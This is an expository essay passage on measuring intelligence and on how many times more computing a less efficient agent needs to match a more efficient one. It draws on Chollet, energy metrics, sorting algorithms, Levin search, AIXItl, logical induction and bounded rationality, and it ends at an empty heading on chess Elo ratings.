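In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. In simplified form, each task contributes:

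skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it gets from training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the training does not supply. Suppose the shortest program that does well in the final test is 1,000 bits long. If it takes 300 bits to produce that program from the shortest one that was perfect in training, the generalisation difficulty is 300/1,000, or 0.3.

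Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 2,000. If each started with knowledge worth 80 games, the first has used 100 games' worth of information and the second 2,080, so the first scores about 21 times as high. Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, since an agent loses reward while it is learning, but it does not adjust for what the agent knew at the start.

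Chollet's formula does not count how much computing a system uses. A system that runs a data centre for a week to learn from three examples can score as high as one that learns the same thing from them on a phone in a second. Agent A could therefore waste most of its computing and still score higher than B, provided it learned from fewer examples.

Chollet also rejected Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all agents on one absolute scale. He thought a test should cover tasks that matter to humans and assume only the knowledge people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects and numbers. He did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of this. *Definitional alignment before capability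 alignment* (2026) warns that the approach may be too narrow, because Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks might measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

### Dividing by energy

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides a system's power use by its weighted score on a set of tasks, so a lower figure is better. Under several assumptions, this figure cannot fall below:

k T ln 2 · F / (α τ)

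The first part, k T ln 2, is the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. F is the energy the hardware uses as a multiple of this minimum, α is the most intelligence the algorithm can get from each erasure, and τ is the running time.

The formula separates waste in the hardware from waste in the program. If the same program runs on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip, and scores the same on both, the difference in energy comes from F. A better program raises α. But the result depends on the assumption that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of erasures, and Perrier says it is unclear how far this holds.

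*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) inverts the ratio, measuring accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule. These two measures can rank systems differently. Suppose two systems are both right 80% of the time, but one draws 100 watts for 2 seconds per question and the other draws 50 watts for 10 seconds. The second has twice the accuracy per watt. But the first uses 200 joules per question instead of 500, so it has 2.5 times the accuracy per joule. Accuracy per joule matters more to someone paying the electricity bill.

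As with bacteria, both ratios can rank a system highly because it uses very little, even if it performs badly. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a device that guesses at random is right 25% of the time and uses almost no energy. Few systems that work out their answers could match its accuracy per joule. Energy figures are useful for comparing systems that meet the same standard. Chollet likewise thought that, in practice, people usually want good enough performance from as few resources as possible.

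### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on the decision it is for. Here is how each one applies to A and B, assuming that their rates of return stay constant:

| Question | What to compare | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which achieves more now? | Total results | A, 100 to 50 |
| Which uses computing better? | Results with equal resources | B, 50 to 5 with 50 units each |
| Which should get 10 more units? | Extra results from the extra units | B, 10 to 1 |
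| Which needs fewer examples to learn a new task? | Chollet's measure | Unknown |
| Which costs less to run? | Energy for the same job at the same standard | Unknown |

Total results matter most when the concern is an agent's effect on the world. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that the idea of a powerful optimisation process is enough for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. Such an AI would be just as dangerous even if it had wasted most of its computing power.

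Efficiency matters more when resources can change. With 50 more units of computing, B would match A's results, whereas A would need 500 more units to improve its own results by the same amount. If B cannot get more computing, it produces half of A's results despite its better method.

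## How much extra resource makes up for a worse method

Agent A gets a tenth as much from each unit of computing as agent B, so it needs 500 units to match what B achieves with 50. The break-even ratio is how many times more resources the less efficient agent needs to equal the more efficient one, and here it is 10. With Hanson's production functions, f_A for A and f_B for B, the general definition is:

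R(r) = s / r, where f_A(s) = f_B(r)

Here r is the amount of resources B has, and s is the amount A needs to get the same result. As long as more resources bring better results, A does better than B if it has more than R(r) times B's resources. A does better with 20 times B's resources, but R depends on the shape of both functions. On some tasks R grows with the size of the problem, and on others no amount of resources is enough.

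### Methods that differ by a constant factor

In the simplest case, each agent's result is proportional to its resources, with efficiencies e_A and e_B. Setting e_A · s equal to e_B · r gives R = s / r = e_B / e_A, which is the same at every scale. To match a rival that wastes nothing, an agent that wastes 90% of its resources needs ten times as much, and one that wastes 99% needs a hundred times as much.

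In *Scalability! But at what COST?*, McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015) used published running times to find how many processor cores systems for analysing large networks needed to beat simple programs running on one core of a high-end laptop. One task was PageRank, which ranks the members of a network by their links, on a Twitter data set with 42 million accounts and 1.5 billion links. Naiad, one of the systems, needed 16 cores to beat the single core, and GraphLab needed 512. A third system, GraphX, did not beat it with any number of cores its developers had reported.

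Ordinary coding decisions can greatly change the break-even point. One version of a Naiad program stored its data in simple arrays and needed 10 cores to beat the laptop. Another version did the same job with a slower kind of table and needed about 100. The slower version sped up more as cores were added, so it looked better by a common measure of quality. McSherry and his co-authors admit that their comparisons are not always fair, but many of the gaps are too large to be explained by unfairness.

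Multiplying several smaller efficiency gaps can overestimate the total gap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing each of several improvements saved in training small language models, known as the compute-equivalent gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold saving.

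### When each doubling adds a fixed amount

On many tasks, results rise more slowly than resources. Suppose every doubling of computing adds g points to a score, as it roughly does for chess programs over some range. Suppose also that r units used with efficiency e are worth e · r units used perfectly. The score is then:

g · log₂(e · r) = g · log₂ e + g · log₂ r

Efficiency and resources are now separate terms in a sum. A is 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10) behind B in efficiency and 4.3 doublings (log₂ 20) ahead in computing. Overall, A is one doubling ahead, so if each doubling adds 50 points, A scores 50 points more than B.

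The break-even ratio is still 10. A's computing is worth 100 perfectly used units and B's is worth 50, whatever the task. The returns curve determines how much that difference matters:

| How results depend on computing | A's result | B's result | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 | 50 | 2 times |
| Square root | 10 | 7.1 | 1.4 times |
| 50 points per doubling | 332 | 282 | 50 points |
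| Steps of lookahead, with 30 options per step | 1 | 1 | None |

In the last row, looking one step ahead means checking 30 sequences, and looking two steps ahead means checking 900, which is more than either agent can check.

B's method may add to the score directly instead of saving computing, perhaps because it contains knowledge that A lacks. The computing A needs to catch up then depends on how much each doubling adds to its score. If B's method is worth 200 points and each doubling adds 50, A needs four doublings, or 16 times the computing. If each doubling adds only 20, A needs ten doublings, or 1,024 times the computing.

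### Costs that grow at different rates

The best-known example of the third case comes from a textbook by Thomas Cormen and colleagues, in the chapter *The Role of Algorithms in Computing*. Two computers sort a list of n numbers. The fast one executes 10 billion instructions a second and uses insertion sort, which puts each number in its place among those already sorted. An expert wrote its code, which takes 2n² instructions. The slow one executes 10 million instructions a second and uses merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. An average programmer wrote its code, which takes 50 n log₂ n instructions.

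To keep up, the computer with insertion sort must be faster by a factor of:

R = 2n² / (50 n log₂ n) = n / (25 log₂ n)

It is 1,000 times as fast, so it finishes first as long as R is below 1,000, which holds up to about 470,000 numbers.

| Numbers to sort | Break-even ratio | Fast computer, insertion sort | Slow computer, merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0002 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
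| 100,000 | 241 | 2 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
| 470,000 | 1,000 | 44 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 10 million | 17,200 | 20,000 seconds | 1,163 seconds |
| 100 million | 150,500 | 23 days | 3.7 hours |

For fewer than about 190 numbers, insertion sort takes fewer instructions than merge sort, so the ratio is less than 1. Which method is more efficient therefore depends on the size of the task.

Faster hardware does not make up for a worse method if people use it for larger problems. Princeton University's *4.1 Performance, 4.2 Sorting and Searching* points out that a computer ten times as fast may also have ten times the memory, so its users may give it problems ten times as large. If the method takes n² steps, a problem ten times as large needs a hundred times as many steps, so the new computer takes ten times as long as the old one took on the smaller problem.

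Many methods take a number of steps close to a constant times a power of n. If the worse method takes c_A · nᵃ steps and the better one c_B · nᵇ, the ratio is:

R = (c_A / c_B) · n^(a − b)

*The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* (Choi, Moses and Thompson, 2023) applies the same reasoning to quantum computers, which are slow but can run some algorithms that ordinary computers cannot. It assumes that an ordinary computer does a million operations in the time a quantum computer of similar price does one. Searching N items takes about N operations on the ordinary computer and √N on the quantum one, so R = √N. The quantum computer is therefore faster only when √N is above a million, which means more than 10¹² items. For a billion items, the ordinary computer is still about 32 times as fast. If the quantum computer must first read in the data, that takes about N operations and cancels the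 advantage.

Gundlach and his co-authors found that the extra computing a worse method needs also grows with scale in AI training. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach an easy target for predicting text and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the amounts of computing typical of 2017, they estimate that it would need about 77 times as much. Measuring the gap on small models would therefore have badly underestimated how much extra computing a large LSTM needs. They also conclude that this kind of progress has helped developers with a lot of computing more than small developers.

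Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collected the history of algorithms for 113 problems and compared their rate of improvement with that of computer hardware. Algorithms had improved faster than hardware for 18% of problems at a size of a thousand items, 30% at a million, and 43% at a billion. For just under half of the problems, algorithms had improved little or not at all even at large sizes, in some cases because the known method was already the best possible.

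### Better growth rates that do not help in practice

According to Cormen's textbook, merge sort is always faster than insertion sort beyond some input size, however small insertion sort's constant factor is. The same is true of any method with a better growth rate, but that size may be far larger than any input anyone will ever have.

The all-pairs shortest paths problem, which asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network, is an extreme case. Textbook methods take time proportional to n³ for n points. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that reduces the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Ignoring constants, a textbook method needs n^0.0005 times as much computation to match it. For a billion points, the new algorithm saves about 1% of the time. To halve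 the time, n would have to be 2²⁰⁰⁰, which has 603 digits.

The constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous, add to the disadvantage. They expect better exponents to follow. Their result matters mainly because it disproves the conjecture that no exponent below 3 was possible. Researchers had used that conjecture to argue that many other problems were hard.

Another case, which has been tested on real machines, is finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. In networks of n points with few links per point, the running time of Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm grows as n log n. In 2025, Duan and colleagues published a method whose time grows as n (log n)^(2/3). The new method is faster only if its constant factor is less than (log₂ n)^(1/3) times Dijkstra's, which is about 2.9 times for ten million points. If its constant were twice Dijkstra's,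 it would be faster in any network of more than 256 points. If the constant were three times as large, the network would need more than about 130 million points, and if it were five times as large, more than about 4 × 10³⁷.

Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, programmed Duan's algorithm and Dijkstra's and ran them on American road maps, grids and random networks. Dijkstra's was typically three to four times as fast. They estimate that a network would need far more than 10⁶⁷ points for Duan's to be faster. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) lists several methods whose running times grow even more slowly, but only tests like Castro's can show whether their constants are small enough to make them useful.

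These two cases are probably not typical. Sherry and Thompson were able to count the actual steps for about two thirds of their problems, and found that better growth rates almost never came with larger constants. They warned that this may not hold for complicated algorithms, whose steps are harder to count, and gave fast matrix multiplication as an example. The new all-pairs algorithm is built on a method of that kind.

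### Ceilings and solved tasks

Some methods have a ceiling on their performance, however many resources they get. Suppose that with x units of computing, A answers a share 0.8 · x / (x + 100) of questions correctly. It gets 64% right with 400 units and 72% with 900, but can never reach 80%. The break-even ratio depends on how many questions B gets right with its 50 units. If B gets 75% right, A needs 1,500 units to match it, a ratio of 30. At 79%, A needs 7,900 units, a ratio of 158. At 81%, A can never match B, so the ratio is infinite. Russell and Subramanian's quickest decision rule has a ceiling of this kind, at 0.2.

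The task can also limit how well any agent performs. Two agents that play noughts and crosses perfectly will always draw, whatever their size or efficiency. In predicting text, even the best model will have some error, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. As two models approach this limit, the gap between their errors must shrink, even if one has used a thousand times as much computing as the other.

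### Can the larger agent run the smaller one's program?

The fast computer in the sorting example could run the slow computer's merge sort code instead of insertion sort, which would cut its time to sort ten million numbers from 20,000 seconds to 1.2 seconds. The dominance argument makes the same point more generally. A larger machine can run any program that a smaller one can, so its best program must be at least as good.

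Russell and Subramanian's definitions make it precise. They write Feasible(M) for all the behaviours that some program can produce on machine M, including when each action happens. If M′ is a larger machine that can do everything M can, then:

Feasible(M) ⊆ Feasible(M′), so the best value on M′ ≥ the best value on M

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Adding options to a set cannot lower the value of the best option. A faster machine can also match a slower one's timing by waiting whenever it finishes early.

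The conclusion holds for the best program, but the agent may be running a different one. If the program stays the same, extra resources can even make results worse. Ronald Graham studied such cases in 1966 in *Bounds for certain multiprocessing anomalies*. Suppose workers have a list of nine jobs that last 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours. Whenever a worker is free, they must take the next job on the list that is ready to start. The four-hour jobs can't start until the last two-hour job on the list is done, and the nine-hour job can't start until the three-hour job is done. Three workers finish everything in 12 hours. Four workers take 15, because they finish the two-hour jobs sooner and move on to the four-hour ones, so nobody is free to start the nine-hour job until hour 6. They could have finished in 12 hours by leaving one worker idle, but the rule does not allow that.

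More memory can similarly make performance worse. Some computers make room for new data by discarding whatever they loaded first. For one sequence of 12 requests, a computer with room for three items loads data 9 times, while one with room for four loads data 10 times.

The larger agent may also be unable to use the better program. In another of McSherry's comparisons, the task was to find which Twitter accounts are connected to each other, directly or through others. The fastest 128-core system took 200 seconds, while a program on a single laptop core took 15 seconds because its algorithm reads each link only once. The large systems used a slower algorithm because it suited the way they divide work among many cores. Their hardware could have run the faster one with different programming. A company with thousands of employees may be in the same position if its procedures rule out a small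 competitor's better method.

The dominance argument also assumes that the larger machine is at least as good in every respect. McSherry and his co-authors note that computing clusters often have slower cores than a laptop, because their owners care more about the total amount of work done. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds on a laptop and its steps must run one after another. A cluster of a thousand cores, each half as fast, can do 500 times as many steps in total, but it needs 20 seconds to run this program, so it would miss a 12-second deadline. Coordinating many parts can cause further delays.

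Finally, the argument leaves out the cost of running a larger machine. Suppose each unit of result earns €1 and each unit of computing costs 8 cents. A makes €100 − €80 = €20, and B makes €50 − €4 = €46. At any price above about 5.3 cents, B makes more. A could fix this by running B's program and switching off any computing it does not need. But if A must pay for all 1,000 units whether it uses them or not, and only 50 units of result are available, it loses €30 even with the best program.

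## Wasteful procedures proved to match every smaller rival

A larger machine can run any program that a smaller one can, but the people who set it up may not know which program is best. Several theorems describe general procedures that match every smaller competitor without this knowledge. The extra resources they need range from four times the speed to more steps than any physical computer could perform.

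### Four times the speed for an unknown deadline

Bounded optimality requires the best program for one exact machine, which is a demanding standard. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, and Russell and Subramanian allowed a similar margin. They call a program l asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a fixed number k such that:

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n above some n₀

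Here M is the machine, and kM is the same machine made k times as fast. The number n measures an environment's complexity, and V* is the value a program gets in the worst environment of that complexity. The program's worst result on the faster machine must therefore be at least as good as any program's worst result on the original. Russell and Subramanian describe such a program as "basically along the right lines", since it needs only a faster machine, and they would be happy with it unless k were enormous.

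The best program usually depends on the deadline, but they also built a universal program that meets this standard for every deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one unit of time, then the best for two units, four, eight and so on. When the deadline comes, the agent acts on the best result so far.

Their example has three decision rules, r₁, r₂ and r₃, which have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. No rule fits into 1 second, r₁ is the best that fits into 2 or 4 seconds, and r₃ is the best that fits into 8. The universal program therefore runs r₁ twice, although the second run achieves nothing, and then runs r₃.

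Suppose again that the deadline is equally likely to come at any time within 10 seconds. On the original machine, the universal program finishes r₁ after 2 seconds and would finish r₃ after 11, which is too late. Its value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, well below the 0.25 of the best program. On a machine four times as fast, it finishes r₁ after 0.5 seconds and r₃ after 2.75, so its value is:

0.225 × 0.2 + 0.725 × 0.7 = 0.5525

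This is more than twice the value of the best program on the slower machine. The best program for the faster machine would get 0.5775, so the waste reduces the value by only about 4%.

Four times the speed is enough for any set of rules. For a deadline of t seconds, the first doubling step that lasts at least t is shorter than 2t. That step and all the earlier ones take less than twice as long as the step alone, so their total is less than 4t. A machine four times as fast completes them all before the deadline. In this example, a machine 2.2 times as fast would be enough to match the best rule at every deadline.

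Russell and Subramanian also tried a universal program on their simulated mail sorter. On a machine four times as fast, it had higher throughput and accuracy than the best program on the original machine at every arrival rate they tested.

The universal program needs a signal when the deadline arrives. If there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the value of the result, someone has to give the program a standard for when to stop. The factor of four makes up only for not knowing the deadline, because the designer must still know the best program for each fixed deadline.

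### Levin search

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a procedure for solving problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The procedure needs no knowledge of how to solve them.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two ways of searching a game tree. One goes deep along each line of play first, and the other looks at all lines to the same depth. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both in parallel, each at half speed, and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone.

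Levin search does the same with every possible program, like the brute-force agent that Achille and Soatto describe. It gives a program of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the computing and checks every answer, so if some program solves the problem, the search takes at most:

2^ℓ × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer)

An ordinary computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version of the search that runs them in turn. The search sets a time budget, runs each sufficiently short program for its share of that budget, then doubles the budget and starts again. This takes at most four times as long as running all the programs at once.

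Levin search matches every program that solves the problem, including those nobody has thought of, and the factor 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem gets. If a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists, Levin search already factors numbers in polynomial time, though with a much larger constant factor.

Each extra bit of program length increases the search time as much as doubling the program's running time does. The search takes about 2⁷⁰ steps to find a 30-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, but about 2⁶⁰ to find a 50-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps, so it finds the longer program first.

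The table shows the longest wait for an answer if the right program needs one millionth of a second, including the check:

| Length of the program | Overhead | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 bits | about 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 1,000 bits | about 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁷ years |

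A thousand bits holds only 125 characters of ordinary text. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have performed about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. Even if each program needed only one step, the computer could have run every program only up to a length of about 118 bits, or 15 characters.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor 2^ℓ to 5. His procedure runs three processes at once. The first uses 10% of the computing to search all possible proofs for ones showing that a program gives the right answers within a certain time. The second uses another 10% to calculate those time limits for the problem at hand. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest limit found so far. Because each program has been proved correct, the procedure does not need to check answers and so applies to more problems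 than Levin search.

Besides the factor of 5, there is a fixed delay for finding the proof, which doubles with each extra bit of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives more than 10³⁰² steps. This delay is negligible compared with the running time only on problems too large to ever come up. Hutter calls these bounds "tremendous" and warns against notation that hides constants, because it treats 10⁴² as 1. *The New AI* considers additive constants generally preferable to multiplicative ones, but notes that either kind may make universal search infeasible.

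### AIXItl

Levin search and Hutter's faster procedure solve well-defined problems. An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has to find out how that environment works, and Hutter's ideal agent AIXI does this with unlimited computing. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter designed a computable version called AIXItl, which he describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Its name contains two limits, a time t and a length l. The procedure has four steps:

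1. Go through all strings of a chosen length, and keep every program for which one of them is a proof that the program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Before each action, run every remaining program for up to t steps. Each one produces a proposed action and an estimate of the future reward.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, observe what happens, and go back to step 3.

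A program overrates itself if it estimates a higher reward than AIXI would expect from following it. Without the first step, a program that always estimated an enormous reward would win every time.

Hutter proved that the winning estimate is always at least as high as that of any rival program of at most l bits and t steps per action, provided a short enough proof shows that the rival never overestimates its own performance. AIXItl needs about t · 2^l steps for each action. With limits of 1,000 bits and a million steps, that is about 10³⁰⁷ steps. Before its first action, it must also check all possible proofs up to a set length, which takes even longer because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

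The theorem compares guaranteed rewards, so an excellent rival without a short proof of its quality may still do better than AIXItl. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also points out that AIXItl can switch programs at any moment, and the new program may do badly in a situation the previous one created, as a chess player might when taking over someone else's game halfway through.

AIXItl's own program is very short. It contains the four steps and the chosen limits, and raising the limits barely lengthens it. AIXItl therefore comes close to replacing agent design with computation alone.

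Hutter gives an example of a task that AIXI can do but AIXItl cannot do in practice. Suppose an agent receives a message in a public-key code, which it could read if it could factor a large public number. AIXI can learn to read the message from very little experience, because the public number determines its factors and AIXI has unlimited computing power. AIXItl could in theory find the factors during its preparation, but no practical amount of preparation would be enough.

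Susumu Katayama proposed stronger versions in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018). He replaced the general programming language with one in which every program eventually stops. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), this version has the same computing-time problem as AIXItl, and simulating even one person's surroundings would require far too large a value of l.

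### A market that no fast trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses Savage's problem of how confident to be about a remote digit of π before computing it. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a reasoner sets the prices, a theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements, and programs called traders buy and sell shares.

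A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit its prices. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a trader exploits the prices if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

This condition rules out many kinds of bad reasoning. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing a statement and its negation at 40 cents each. A trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1, without knowing what the statement means. Or suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for remote digits. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who buys every time makes an average of 5 cents a share. A logical inductor's prices for such statements must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits better.

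Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm for setting such prices. On day n it takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader. It then tries sets of prices until it finds one at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. Such prices always exist because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. Over all days the large trader gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … dollars, or $1. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the large trader would too, so no trader can make unlimited profits.

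The guarantee is extremely weak over any realistic period, because a reasoner could satisfy it while making the same mistake for longer than the universe will last. The algorithm combines infinitely many traders by giving the kth trader on the list, with losses limited to b dollars, a weight of 2^(−k−b). The proof implies that this trader's profit stays below 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars, which is about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars for the thousandth trader with a loss limit of $1.

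Setting the prices is also extremely slow. To test one set of prices, the algorithm checks every combination of true and false for the statements. With 100 statements, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify the total running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices, but they call it "abysmal". They also proved that no computable rule can calculate how long any logical inductor will take to become confident of a given provable statement. Such a rule could be used to determine whether any statement has a proof, which no program can do in general.

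A further problem for an agent with a particular decision to make is that nobody can tell the algorithm to concentrate on one question. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes the theory for giving no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task, and suggests improving it toward providing them.

### Learning whose advice to follow

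In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) applied a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each. It considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- In the long run, its own estimates of its rewards are not too high on average.
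- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take 0.6 for certain or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which yields 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can expect less than 0.6 only finitely often. Since the agent must not overestimate its rewards, it has to earn at least 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict the digits, it can reach that average only by taking the certain option almost every time. By the same reasoning, whenever a fast program can identify an option with a guaranteed reward, the agent will come to earn at least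 that much on average.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis can bid up to the balance of its account. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent earns by following its advice. Hypotheses that bid more than they earn back lose money until they can no longer win. All hypotheses also receive small regular payments, so each one eventually gets another chance.

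This agent needs little more computing time than the hypotheses on its list. If every hypothesis takes time g(t) in round t, up to a constant factor, the agent needs only g(t) · q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The agent does need this extra factor. If it were as fast as the hypotheses, one of them could run the agent's own program, always recommend an option the agent was not going to take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would have no grounds for rejecting it.

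Using little computing per round makes the agent learn slowly. With q(t) times as much computing as one hypothesis needs, the agent can run roughly q(t) hypotheses in round t. If q(t) is log₂ t, it first runs the thousandth hypothesis around round 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If q(t) is t, it does so in round 1,000, but by then it needs a thousand times as much computing as one hypothesis.

The payments can also cause long delays. In an example from the proof, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n · i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 a round and the thousandth could earn 0.6. The thousandth must save more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, which takes about 10²¹⁷¹⁴⁷ rounds. With payments of 1/(√n · i²), which also satisfy the conditions of the proof, it takes about 62 billion rounds. An agent using either payment schedule is rational by this definition, but the second schedule is much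 better for an agent with a limited lifetime.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave sensibly only in the limit. In return, they can construct such agents for general tasks, while designing a bounded-optimal program is usually hard. They also rule out a theory of how to make the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, writing that "such a theory cannot exist".

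### Could a better search avoid the overhead?

The huge factors in these theorems are upper limits, so a better procedure might have far smaller ones. Silva (2026) investigated this in *The program is still there* for the task of finding a program that generates a given sequence of numbers. He considered methods that learn about a candidate program only from its score, meaning how much of the sequence it reproduces. These include Levin search and methods that imitate evolution by changing programs and keeping the better ones.

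Such methods do well when each correct change raises the score, but they have difficulty when several parts of the program must change together before the score rises. Suppose a program has ten slots, each with 54 possible operations, and the score stays the same until all ten are right. Each slot has 53 alternatives to its starting operation, so in the worst case any method that uses only scores must try about 53¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷, candidates.

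Under certain conditions, Silva derived a law that connects knowledge and search:

bits of knowledge + log₂(candidates left to try) ≥ c · K − a small correction

K is the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, and c is a number slightly below 1, for example 0.995 with 54 operations. Knowledge means any restatement of the problem that makes the search easier, measured by the length of its description. Each bit of knowledge can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. With no knowledge, the number of candidates is close to Levin search's 2^ℓ, so no other method that uses only scores can do much better in the worst case.

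Methods that also examine the data can avoid so much guessing on some problems. In one of Silva's examples, a program contains 40 unknown choices between 0 and 1, and the score stays at zero unless all of them are right. Guessing takes about 550 billion attempts on average. But the choices are the binary digits of a number that anyone can calculate from the first term of the sequence, with a few arithmetic operations per digit.

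The shortcut works only for sequences of that kind. If functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers generally assume, then every polynomial-time method fails on almost all of some family of sequences, even though each sequence in it has a short, fast program. Silva's system, which combines both approaches, found a generating program for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, or 61%. Many of these were duplicates, however, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences.

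### Useless in practice, or a price list?

The critics are clearly right that none of these procedures except Russell and Subramanian's is usable as it stands. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* attributes the limited use of Levin search to its huge constant, and *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* calls the computing time of AIXItl impossible. The people who proved the theorems mostly agree. Hutter thinks removing the factor 2^l without losing generality will almost certainly be very difficult, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use".

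Hutter defends AIXI as theory. He argues that it reduces the problem of artificial intelligence to questions about computing, and that a formal theory is often a great step towards a solution even if nobody can compute its answers. Garrabrant and colleagues also defend their algorithm as theory, comparing it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which, like AIXI, no computer can run. Solomonoff's basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning, where combining several models often works well.

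The same approach is practical when the list of candidates is short. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* discusses the choice between depth-first and breadth-first search, where the wrong one can be 10,000 or more times slower. Running both in parallel takes at most twice as long as using the better one alone. The overhead is enormous only when the list contains every possible program.

The best reason to take the theorems seriously seems to be that they show how much extra computing an agent needs to make up for missing knowledge. The amount depends on how much the agent doesn't know. An agent that knows how to solve a task but not when the answer is due needs four times the speed. An agent that knows that the right method is one of 20 needs 20 times the computing. An agent that knows only that the right program has 1,000 bits may need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much.

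Agent A has 20 times as much computing power as agent B. If B's method is on a list of 20 and A can easily check answers, A can run all 20 side by side and finish about when B does. Twenty times the computing power thus makes up for about 4.3 bits of missing knowledge about B's program, and a million times makes up for about 20 bits. If A's code wastes nine steps in ten, however, A can run only two methods at B's speed.

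## Evidence from chess and Hex programs

Most universal procedures are too slow to run, so evidence about real break-even ratios has to come from programs that people use. Board games are a good source of this evidence because strength is easy to measure. Two programs can play thousands of games against each other, and a tester can give one of them ten times as much computing time without changing its code. Nobody can do the same with two people or two companies. For chess programs, testers often measure computing by the number of positions a program searches before each move.

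### Elo ratings

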